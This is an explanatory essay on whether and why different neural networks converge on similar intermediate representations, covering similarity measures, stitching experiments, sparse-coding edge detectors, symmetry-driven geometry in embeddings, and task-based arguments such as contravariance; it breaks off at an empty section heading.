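# Why different neural networks might converge on the same intermediate representations

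## What it means for two networks to share an intermediate representation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program feeds in example inputs, compares the output for each with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The examples are labeled photographs for an image classifier, and text with some words held back for a language model. Nobody specifies what the network should compute between input and output.

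Researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find features that engineers had earlier built by hand. The early layers of image classifiers tend to contain detectors for edges at particular angles, as hand-written vision software did. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, information about parts of speech is easiest to read from earlier layers, and information about sentence structure from later ones. Older text-processing programs ran in roughly the same order. Networks also resemble each other in ways that don't correspond to anything engineers designed. Researchers still disagree about how similar the intermediate representations of separately trained networks are, and why.

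### Layers, representations, features and probes

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each position in the new list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is that neuron's activation. The whole list is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and it is intermediate if the layer lies between the network's input and output.

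*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a representation as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. For example, a thousand photographs and a layer of 512 neurons give a table of 1,000 rows and 512 columns. To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same inputs through both and compares the two tables. Each row must correspond to the same input in both tables, but the columns don't have to correspond, and the tables can have different numbers of them. Papers in the field often call the measured similarity "alignment", which here has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values.

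A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction in the representation tracks. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often test whether a representation carries some property by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the representation as its only input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used simple probes on every layer of several image classifiers. In the shallower networks, the probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth. In a network with eight times the usual number of layers, it stopped rising less than halfway up, so the remaining layers added nothing the probe could detect. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from that layer, but not whether the rest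 of the network uses it.

### Three claims that often travel together

Training normally starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program on the same data end with different weights. One claim about convergence is that these runs still produce similar representations. A stronger claim is that networks learn similar representations even when they differ in architecture, training data, objective, or type of input, such as pictures and text. A third claim is that a network's representations resemble those in a pipeline that people designed, as when a classifier contains edge detectors. Writers on the subject easily shift between these claims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

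Kornblith and colleagues trained two image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For one intermediate layer, they found the two directions along which the first network's representations of the test pictures varied most, and coloured each picture by its position along them. When they plotted the same pictures along the second network's own two main directions, the colours fell into a similar pattern, although no engineer had specified those directions. They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, had similar early layers, while similarity to untrained networks was much lower. This second result extends the finding to networks trained on different data, but it isn't evidence about human-designed pipelines.

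The inference also fails in the other direction. An edge detector in the first layer of one classifier does match old vision software, but researchers can't infer from that match whether the seventh layers of two classifiers have anything in common.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) names two extremes of agreement between networks. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-performing network has its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. Placing real networks between these extremes requires first defining when two representations count as the same.

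### The same up to what?

If you reorder the neurons in a layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the activations are listed in a different order but the network computes the same function. Any useful definition of sameness therefore has to allow some changes. Two representations are "the same up to" a change if applying that change to one produces the other.

How much to allow is a real choice. Take a layer with two neurons in network A, one that detects horizontal edges and one that detects vertical edges. Network B has the same representation rotated by 45 degrees:

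| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Horizontal edge | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Vertical edge | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both edges | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Every distance between images is the same in the two networks. The horizontal and vertical edges, for instance, lie 1.41 apart in both. But no neuron in B does what a neuron in A does. B's first neuron computes the difference between horizontal and vertical, and its second computes their total. Over these four images, the correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B never exceeds 0.71 in absolute value. A probe for vertical edges still works perfectly on both networks, because subtracting B's first neuron from its second recovers the vertical signal up to a constant factor. The two representations are therefore identical when judged by their geometry or by what can be read out of them,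 even though the networks share no individual detectors.

Klabunde and colleagues list six families of change that researchers commonly allow:

| Allowed change | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Kept | Kept |
| Rotating or reflecting the space | Kept | Kept |
| Scaling everything by one factor | All multiplied by that factor | Kept |
| Shifting everything by one vector | Kept | Generally lost |
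| Any invertible linear map | Generally lost | Generally lost |
| Any invertible linear map plus a shift | Generally lost | Generally lost |

There is a decent argument for treating two representations as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Such a map can stretch some directions and squeeze others, but it destroys no information, so the next layer's weights can absorb its inverse and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this but argued against ignoring such maps for two reasons. First, they proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can give every such representation the same score, provided the activations are linearly independent across inputs. Second, they argued that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training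 method, learns high-variance directions first, and networks from different random starts agree on which directions those are. A measure that ignores scale misses this agreement.

The choice of similarity measure can greatly change the result. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer classifier, matched each layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another, and checked whether the two layers corresponded. With canonical correlation analysis, which is invariant to any invertible linear map, the match was correct 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how they averaged the correlations. With their own measure, which is invariant only to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, it was correct 99.3% of the time on the same networks. (The 99.3% is the rate of correct matches, not the degree of similarity between the representations.) This test rests on the assumption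 that corresponding layers should match best. That is reasonable for copies of one architecture, but it means that choosing a measure by this test partly presupposes the expected answer.

Treating two representations as the same when they differ only by a rotation can also be too permissive. Klabunde and colleagues point to word representations whose axes have meanings, such as a scale from dark to bright. Rotating the space would destroy what makes these representations interpretable. Bansal and colleagues note that shuffling an image's pixels is mathematically a rotation or reflection, even though it destroys the image's spatial layout.

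### Four ways of scoring agreement

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two representations agree about which inputs are close together. For each input, we find its k nearest neighbours in each representation, count how many neighbours the two lists share, and divide by k. Suppose k is 2. If the two images closest to image 1 are images 2 and 3 in network A, and images 2 and 4 in network B, the lists share one image out of two, so image 1 scores one half. The average over all images is the score for the pair of networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to compare 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, with k set to 10. The score can also compare a vision model with a language model, using the neighbours of each picture in the first and the neighbours of its caption in the second. It ignores the order of the neighbours,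 how far away they are, and everything about inputs outside the two lists. Huh and colleagues chose it partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, was worth measuring.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the measure that did so well at matching layers. It uses all pairs of inputs. After subtracting each neuron's average activation, one computes the dot product between every two inputs' representations, which gives a square table of similarities for each network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as long vectors, and runs from 0 to 1. If X and Y are the two centred activation tables, the linear version is

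CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, as intended. It also comes close to ignoring directions in which the representation varies little, because each direction enters with a weight proportional to its variance in both networks. Suppose that two networks share one direction with variance 10, and that each also has a second direction, with variance 1, that is unrelated to anything in the other. The shared direction contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the top of the fraction, the unrelated ones contribute nothing, and the bottom comes to 101. The score is 0.99, although half of the directions have no counterpart. CKA does respond to some things that one might prefer it to disregard, such as duplicated neurons, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out.

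Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain regions, species and models whose units cannot be matched one to one. For each of two systems, the researcher tabulates how dissimilar the representations of each pair of inputs are, then correlates the two tables. RSA ignores which unit is which and the overall scale of the dissimilarities. Klabunde and colleagues note that whether it also ignores rotation depends on the dissimilarity measure. Rotating a representation leaves straight-line distances unchanged but generally changes another common measure, one minus the correlation across neurons.

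Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's representation. The experimenter freezes the early layers of network B and the later layers of network A, joins them with a simple map, typically linear, and trains only the map, on A's task. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus A's own error. A penalty near zero means that A's later layers work about as well on B's representation as on A's. The choice of permitted maps determines which representations count as the same. For image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a map that mixes the channels (the different detectors) at each position in the image but cannot move information between positions, so shuffled pixels would count as a difference. Stitching ignores anything in B's representation that A's later layers don't use. Appending a thousand columns of random numbers to B's representation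 would lower CKA, but the stitching map could drop them. The result can also depend on the direction of stitching, since A's later layers may work on B's representation even when B's later layers don't work on A's.

All four measures treat the two edge-detecting networks above as a perfect match, provided RSA uses straight-line distance and stitching uses a linear map. Two networks can therefore score high on any of these measures without having any matching neurons. The measures also have other faults. For example, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some scores tend to rise merely because the networks are larger.

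### The early stitching experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching. Their receiving network was AlexNet, the image classifier that had set off the deep learning boom two years earlier, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The donors were networks of similar but not identical structure. One had also been through ImageNet, one had learned to classify scenes from a collection called Places, and one had learned from a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced AlexNet's early layers with a donor's, up to a chosen convolutional layer, and trained the joining map on ImageNet pictures. AlexNet on its own got 43% of its first guesses wrong. The stitched networks had these error rates:

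| Layers replaced | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Mixed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a joining map, the error was above 99%, so the donors' neurons did not line up with AlexNet's. But a linear map could align the early layers with almost no loss. At the fifth layer, the Places donor raised the error by 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for the ImageNet donor. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers hold a generic code for images and that the fifth is more specific to the task. They could also have tested agreement with human design directly by using a hand-built image descriptor as the donor, but their stitching experiments used only networks.

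Seven years later, Bansal and colleagues tested this more systematically. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, in several architectures, and stitched each pair at every layer. The error rose by at most 3 percentage points. On ImageNet they compared ordinary supervised training with self-supervised methods, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures and sees labels only when a simple final classifier is added. Stitching supervised and self-supervised networks together raised the error by at most about 5 points. For one comparison of supervised and self-supervised training on CIFAR-10, they also computed CKA, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while stitching never raised the error by more than 3 points. Someone who saw only the CKA figures could easily have concluded that parts of the two networks were quite different.

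Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on degraded labels. One network learned only to tell animals from objects, and others learned from partly or wholly random labels. The first half of each network's layers could replace those of a normally trained network, except where every label was random. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures also raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it. To check that the joining map alone could not explain these results, they stitched in an untrained network and found a high penalty, especially at deeper layers.

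These experiments are good evidence that networks end up compatible across repeated training runs, and across quite different training objectives. They are weaker evidence about different kinds of network, since Bansal and colleagues mostly stitched within a single architecture and worked only with images. A low penalty shows that the later layers can use what they receive, but not that both networks extracted the same information from the image. Bansal and colleagues took it to mean that the two networks have essentially equivalent internal representations. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) undercut that interpretation in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by stitching even clustered random noise into trained image classifiers.

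### The rival explanations

If at least some of the agreement is real, it may arise because the statistics of natural images and text favour particular features, such as edges, whatever the network is for. The task may also require any system that solves it to work things out in a similar order. Some researchers hold the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits generally form in different networks. Huh and colleagues make the boldest proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Sceptics reply that the networks have much of their data and design in common, which might be enough to explain the agreement, or that part of the agreement comes from the measures themselves.

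## The case that data statistics favour particular features

Real photographs and text are highly regular. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and "December" appears near "January" far more often than it would by chance. A system with limited capacity can use such regularities to represent its inputs more efficiently, and some codes (rules for turning inputs into representations) do this better than others. In its strongest form, the data-driven explanation of convergence holds that the best code depends almost entirely on the data rather than the learner. Two networks with nothing in common except the regularities in their inputs would then find similar features, and an engineer could easily find them by hand too.

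If data statistics favour particular features, then features should change when the data change and stay much the same when the learner changes. There is good evidence that features follow the data, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on the learner.

### Barlow's redundancy argument

The argument began in neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed three functions for the relays between an animal's sense organs and the rest of its nervous system. One was to recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused, where capacity is the greatest rate at which the channel could carry information.

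Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each bright half the time and match 90% of the time. Two separate on-off signals have a capacity of 2 bits, but the pair carries only 1.47 bits of information because the second pixel is largely predictable from the first. The redundancy is 27%. If the first pixel is sent unchanged and the second is replaced with a signal that is on only when the two pixels differ, the receiver can still work out both. The new signal is on only 10% of the time, and Barlow's formula gives a line that is active so rarely a capacity of 0.47 bits. The joint capacity is then 1.47 bits, so the redundancy is zero. The new signal is also a crude edge detector, since it is on exactly when one pixel is bright and the other is dark.

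Barlow offered the idea as a guide for experiments and admitted that his simplifying assumptions, such as noiseless signals, could be badly wrong. Several groups later trained algorithms on photographs, hoping to obtain features like those of simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that each respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale.

### Learning edges from photographs

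By their own account, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, were the first to obtain a complete set. They assumed that a small image patch I is a weighted sum of basic patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The patterns are the same for all patches, while the weights a₁, a₂ and so on differ from patch to patch. They then searched for the patterns that minimise

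E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ),

averaged over many patches. The first term compares the patch with its reconstruction, pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared errors. If it stood alone, any set of patterns rich enough to rebuild the patches would do equally well. The second term is the cost of spreading activity over many weights, with λ setting its importance and σ a fixed scale. One of the functions that they used for S was log(1 + x²). Suppose that σ is 1 and that two weights must have squares adding up to 1. Putting everything on one weight costs log 2, or 0.69, while splitting it equally costs 2 log 1.5, or 0.81. The term therefore favours sparse codes, which describe each patch with a few strongly active patterns and leave the rest near zero.

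Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of natural scenery to even out coarse and fine detail, then cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from them. They started with 192 random patterns. For each patch, the program found the weights that minimised E, and after every hundred patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce E further. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the patterns had become small oriented edges and bars, each at its own position and scale. They were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with roughly 2 times for those of simple cells in the cortex. They also resembled wavelets, the localised wave patterns that engineers had already designed by hand to represent images.

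To test whether the method had a built-in preference for small oriented patterns, Olshausen and Field also ran it on artificial images. It learned single pixels when the images were built from a few isolated bright pixels, gratings when they were built from a few gratings that stretched across the whole patch, and small oriented patterns when they contained those. This is the best evidence in the paper for the data-driven view, because the objective stayed the same and the features changed with the data. Three different choices of the sparseness function S also gave qualitatively similar results on the photographs, so its exact form matters little.

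Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, also obtained edge detectors, using a different method called independent component analysis (ICA). A filter is a set of weights applied to the pixels of an image patch, and ICA looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that the output of one gives no information about the output of another. Their objective has no reconstruction error and no explicit sparseness term. They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the filters became small oriented edge detectors, and several random starts gave qualitatively the same result.

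But the two methods are less independent than they look. Bell and Sejnowski pass each output through an S-shaped function, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming that the independent components are sparse. Preprocessing also matters. The patterns from their own photographs were less localised than Olshausen and Field's, but became similar when they used Olshausen's filtered photographs. So two related objectives both yield edges, but this doesn't show that any learner would find them.

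### The same photographs under another objective

Both pairs of researchers also tried principal component analysis (PCA) on their photographs. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. It gives waves that extend across the whole patch instead of edges, even though its outputs are uncorrelated, which sounds close to Barlow's goal.

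Bell and Sejnowski explain why the pairwise correlations between pixels can't determine a single set of filters. If a set of filters gives uncorrelated outputs with equal variance, any rotation of those outputs is also uncorrelated, so there are infinitely many such sets. Choosing among them takes a further requirement. Bell and Sejnowski compared three sets with uncorrelated outputs, using kurtosis to measure sparseness. Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and higher when most outputs are near zero and a few are large.

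| Further requirement | Resulting filters | Kurtosis of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Filters at right angles to each other (PCA) | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric filter matrix | A dot one pixel wide with a contrasting surround | 4.5 |
| Outputs as independent as possible (ICA) | Small oriented edges | 10.04 |

The same photographs can therefore yield waves, dots or edges, depending on the objective. This means the strongest form of the data-driven view, that data alone determine the features, is false.

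A weaker version of the argument still holds. A defender can fairly say that PCA could not have found edges, and that learners which use the higher-order structure of images, and prefer sparse or independent features, do find them. PCA uses only pairwise correlations, which miss most of what makes a picture recognisable. Any image is a sum of waves, and an edge occurs where waves of many frequencies line up. Pairwise correlations depend on how strong each wave is, but not on how the waves line up. When Olshausen and Field scrambled the alignment and kept the strengths, PCA returned components that looked identical to those from real photographs, although the scrambled images were just noise.

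This explanation is less certain for the edge detectors in image classifiers. A classifier is normally trained to reduce errors in the labels it predicts, with no reconstruction term and no explicit requirement for independence. Its first layer might learn to detect edges because they describe photographs efficiently, but neither paper tested this. The pictures alone may also not be enough. When Bansal and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures with entirely random labels, its early layers could not replace those of a normally trained network.

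### Why symmetry puts the months on a circle

PCA finds waves in photographs, rather than edges, because the statistics of photographs are roughly the same at every position. The correlation between two pixels therefore depends mainly on how far apart they are and in what direction. This is called translation symmetry, because shifting both pixels by the same amount doesn't change their correlation. Whenever it holds, the directions of greatest variation are waves. The same mathematics explains why language models' representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle.

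Suppose that we score how strongly each pair of months co-occurs in text. The score is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for adjacent months (including December and January) and 0 for every other pair. This gives a table M of 12 rows and 12 columns. An eigenvector of M is a list of twelve numbers that M turns into a multiple of itself, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Take the list with entries vⱼ = cos(2πkj/12), where j is the number of the month and k is a whole number. This is a wave that completes k cycles a year. Multiplying it by M replaces each entry with itself plus half of each neighbour:

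vⱼ + ½vⱼ₋₁ + ½vⱼ₊₁ = (1 + cos(2πk/12)) vⱼ,

because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b. The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + cos(2πk/12). The same calculation works for sines.

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One constant list | 2 |
| 1 | A sine and a cosine | 1.87 |
| 2 | A sine and a cosine | 1.50 |
| 3 | A sine and a cosine | 1.00 |
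| 4 | A sine and a cosine | 0.50 |
| 5 | A sine and a cosine | 0.13 |
| 6 | One alternating list | 0 |

To turn M into vectors for the months, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Month j's coordinates are the jth entries of the resulting lists. The dot product of any two months' vectors then equals their entry in M. The constant eigenvector gives every month the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the pair with k = 1, which gives month j the coordinates

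(0.56 cos(30°·j), 0.56 sin(30°·j)).

These twelve points lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. Adding one coordinate from the next pair bends the circle into a saddle shape.

June and December end up on opposite sides of the circle, although M gives them the same score as June and September, 0. If we keep all the coordinates, both pairs are equally far apart. The year-long order appears only when we keep just the leading directions, which account for 37% of the variation around the average. Symmetry guarantees waves but not a circle, because the slowest wave leads only if co-occurrence falls off suitably with the interval between months. If each month co-occurred mainly with the month half a year away, faster waves would lead.

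### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that real text comes close to this idealised case. They began with word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from co-occurrence statistics. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of words i and j appearing within 16 words of each other, with nearer pairs counting more, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' overall frequencies, the relevant score is

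Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

In a table of word co-occurrences, the entry for two words is positive when they appear together more often than chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues showed in 2025 that word2vec, a widely used embedding algorithm, approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of this table. If the table has a known symmetry, one can therefore calculate the shape of the embeddings without training a model.

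In 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, the co-occurrence of two months depended mostly on the interval between them and fell off roughly exponentially. The embeddings formed the predicted loop, except that "May" was out of place because the word has another meaning. For the years from 1700 to 2020, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples, and the embeddings formed one. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily. I find those kinks quite persuasive, because the geometry departs from the prediction just where the data depart from the symmetry. For US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance predicted slow variations across the map, and the embeddings showed them.

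The calculation also explains why linear probes can read dates and map coordinates from language models. A weighted sum of sine and cosine waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. A linear probe can therefore recover the year from the wave-like coordinates. Since word co-occurrences are enough to produce a timeline, a successful probe for dates doesn't show that the network needed one for its task.

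Even here, the result depends on where training starts as well as on the data and objective. Many embedding algorithms learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Karkada and colleagues note that the optimum then determines the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which could stretch the circle into a long ellipse. To obtain the circle, they assume that the context vectors start as a rotated copy of the word vectors, and show that the two sets then stay matched in the way the result requires.

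Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes for months, years and states in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The way Gemma divides text into units, called tokens, also affected its representations. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so 1735 and 1835 had similar representations. For states, the largest direction of variation mostly tracked whether the name took two tokens, as "New York" does, and they set that direction aside before looking for geography.

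### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The circle does not come only from month names appearing near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they again left out "May" when finding the main directions). The dot products between months also came close to the deleted co-occurrence scores.

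Other words carry the same information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller test with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the circle again survived the deletion. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. In Karkada and colleagues' mathematical model, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

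This is a stronger argument for convergence than the circle itself. Two models could train on texts that mention months together at very different rates and still learn nearly the same arrangement, as long as both texts contain plenty of seasonal vocabulary. The effect depends partly on compression, because an embedding with as many dimensions as there are words has room to reproduce the deleted entries.

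Karkada and colleagues edited the co-occurrence table, although the abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Editing the table is a gentler change, because deleting a sentence also deletes its seasonal words. The researchers did not retrain a language model on altered text, so it is an inference that Gemma's circle would survive in the same way.

### Chords and stars

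Months have a particularly simple symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to much more general symmetries. Mathematicians describe a symmetry by its group, the collection of all changes that leave something the same. For the months, the changes are shifts around the calendar. Storan and colleagues proved that if a group leaves the co-occurrence table of a family of words unchanged, the embedding's coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations, which are the simplest pieces its action can be broken into. For shifts around a circle, those pieces are sine and cosine waves.

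Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western harmony. Transposing a chord moves all its notes up or down together, and inverting it exchanges major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table that treats all chord pairs related by these changes as equivalent accounted for 82% of the variation in co-occurrence. The theory then predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, the most prominent being the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to organise keys. The average cosine between predicted and actual chord positions was 0.98 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.40 for shuffled chord labels. The theorem guarantees this geometry once the table has the symmetry, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The same circle also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind current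 language models) trained on chord sequences, which is stronger evidence. The cosine there was 0.91, although Storan and colleagues had picked the layer for its strong signs of this structure. Another group had already found the circle of fifths in embeddings from about 89,000 popular songs, so very different music can lead to the same arrangement.

They also reanalysed a finding by Berdnikov and Liokumovich that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts that this sphere is the first of several patterns, which appear as blocks of three, five, seven and more directions and correspond to increasingly fine waves on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the first four directions mostly matched the block of three, and the next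 four mostly matched the block of five. The extra direction among the first four largely separated stars from constellations. Five of the seven models they examined showed the blocks in the predicted order.

The evidence is weakest on the connection between these models and their training text. Storan and colleagues were using stored activations from Mistral, not the text that had produced them, so they checked the symmetry in the model's representations. To look for it in text, they selected four of 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them tracked position in the sky. Embeddings from those books placed objects on the sphere with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions, but selecting the books this way made that result easier to get. In a much larger sample of Wikipedia text, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position. Mistral's training data probably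 included many star guides, but it could also have included tables of coordinates, and the experiment can't show which of these produced the sphere.

### What pairwise statistics leave out

The two papers on symmetry cover several kinds of model, but few examples of most:

| Study | Model | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Karkada and colleagues | Word embeddings from Wikipedia | Months, years, US states |
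| Karkada and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole texts into vectors | US states |
| Karkada and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, a language model | Months, years, US states |
| Storan and colleagues | Word embeddings from Wikipedia and astronomy books | Months, stars and constellations |
| Storan and colleagues | Chord embeddings and ChordBERT | Major and minor triads |
| Storan and colleagues | Seven large language models | Stars and constellations |

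The theorems apply only to the embeddings, in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears. In a language model, a word's representation changes from layer to layer and depends on the words before it. For example, when Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" was out of place on the circle in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded over successive layers. Pairwise co-occurrence can explain the circle, but not how the later layers separate the month from the other meanings of "May". Karkada and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the geometry of hierarchies, such as the relation between "animal" and "dog".

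Pairwise statistics may still shape the deeper layers indirectly. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned simple correlations between words before more complicated ones, and suggest that later computations build on that early structure. This is plausible, and the sphere in Mistral was clearest at layer 72, so the geometry can persist far into a network. But we can't infer from its persistence which computations the network performs on it.

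The work on images has a similar limit. Olshausen and Field left open whether higher-order statistics could explain the strongly nonlinear responses of later stages in the visual system. Bell and Sejnowski pointed out that recognising an object after it has moved, turned or changed size requires more than linear filters. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching results fit this pattern, since the donor's task mattered little for the first two layers and a great deal by the fifth.

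## The case that the task dictates the stages

The statistics of images and text explain a network's early features better than its later ones, which many researchers try to explain by the task instead. If there are only a few good ways to do the task, separately trained networks should end up using the same ones. If some steps also depend on the results of others, the networks should carry them out in the same order, and an engineer who thought the problem through might arrive at that order too.

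### Fewer solutions to harder problems

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a well-known version of this argument, the contravariance principle, in a 2021 preprint that became a journal article in 2024. The principle addresses a pattern in neuroscience, which Yamins and Nayebi describe in *Contravariance Theory*. Weighted sums of the neurons in an image classifier can predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures, and classifiers that are better at their own task tend to predict them better. Early layers best match early visual areas and later layers best match later ones, although nobody trained the classifiers to resemble a brain. The argument runs as follows:

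1. One task is harder than another if every system that solves it also solves the other.
2. The harder task therefore has no more solutions than the easier one, and usually fewer.
3. If a task has few solutions, any two of them are probably alike in the ways that matter for the task.
4. Training and evolution have both produced systems that succeed at hard tasks, such as recognising objects.

It follows that these systems should resemble each other, even though they arose independently.

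If a harder task is one that includes an easier task, then harder tasks have fewer solutions by definition, at least among networks of a fixed size. A network that can identify a thousand kinds of object can also detect whether a picture contains a dog, so the solutions to the first task are a subset of the solutions to the second. But this definition can't rank tasks such as translation and chess, because neither includes the other.

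It is much less certain that having fewer solutions makes them more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, objects that the dissimilarity of the solutions matters, not their number. Suppose five solutions lie at 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10 on some scale of design. The average distance between any two of them is 4. If a harder task rules out the three at 5, the remaining two are 10 apart. Extra constraints can't increase the greatest distance between solutions, but they can easily increase the average distance.

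Some evidence suggests that harder tasks make networks more similar in some respects. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back in. On harder tasks, the activity of separately trained networks followed more similar patterns over time, but their weights differed more. Yamins and Nayebi explain this by noting that many sets of weights can carry out the same computation, for example with the neurons reordered or some left unused. So a harder task may allow fewer computations without allowing fewer sets of weights.

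They also concede that the original principle lacked a precise mathematical definition of difficulty. They measure difficulty as the smallest number of nonlinear units a layer needs to reach a given error, and they prove a version of the principle for networks without redundant parts. Applying the measure to a real task requires estimating that number, which they leave to future work.

### Many tasks at once

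Huh and colleagues extend the argument from hard tasks to large numbers of tasks. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Each training example and each objective adds a constraint, so fewer representations remain possible for a model trained on more data and more objectives. Predicting the next word counts as many tasks on this view, since the text might be a recipe, a proof or a court judgment.

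Huh and colleagues make a bolder claim than contravariance, which compares two solutions to the same task. They compare models trained on different tasks, so their claim also requires those tasks to place similar demands on the representation. They report that vision models that solved more of the tasks in a standard collection had more similar representations than weaker models did. The hypothesis predicts this correlation, but models that solve more tasks may also be more alike in size and training data, which could explain the similarity.

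Model size is another difficulty, because a larger network has more ways to compute the same outputs, so the set of solutions can grow even as the number of tasks increases. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree on all their training data and still have different internal representations. They answer that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that larger ones favour them more strongly. This may well be right, but it means the task alone doesn't determine the representation.

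### Counting the representations that survive

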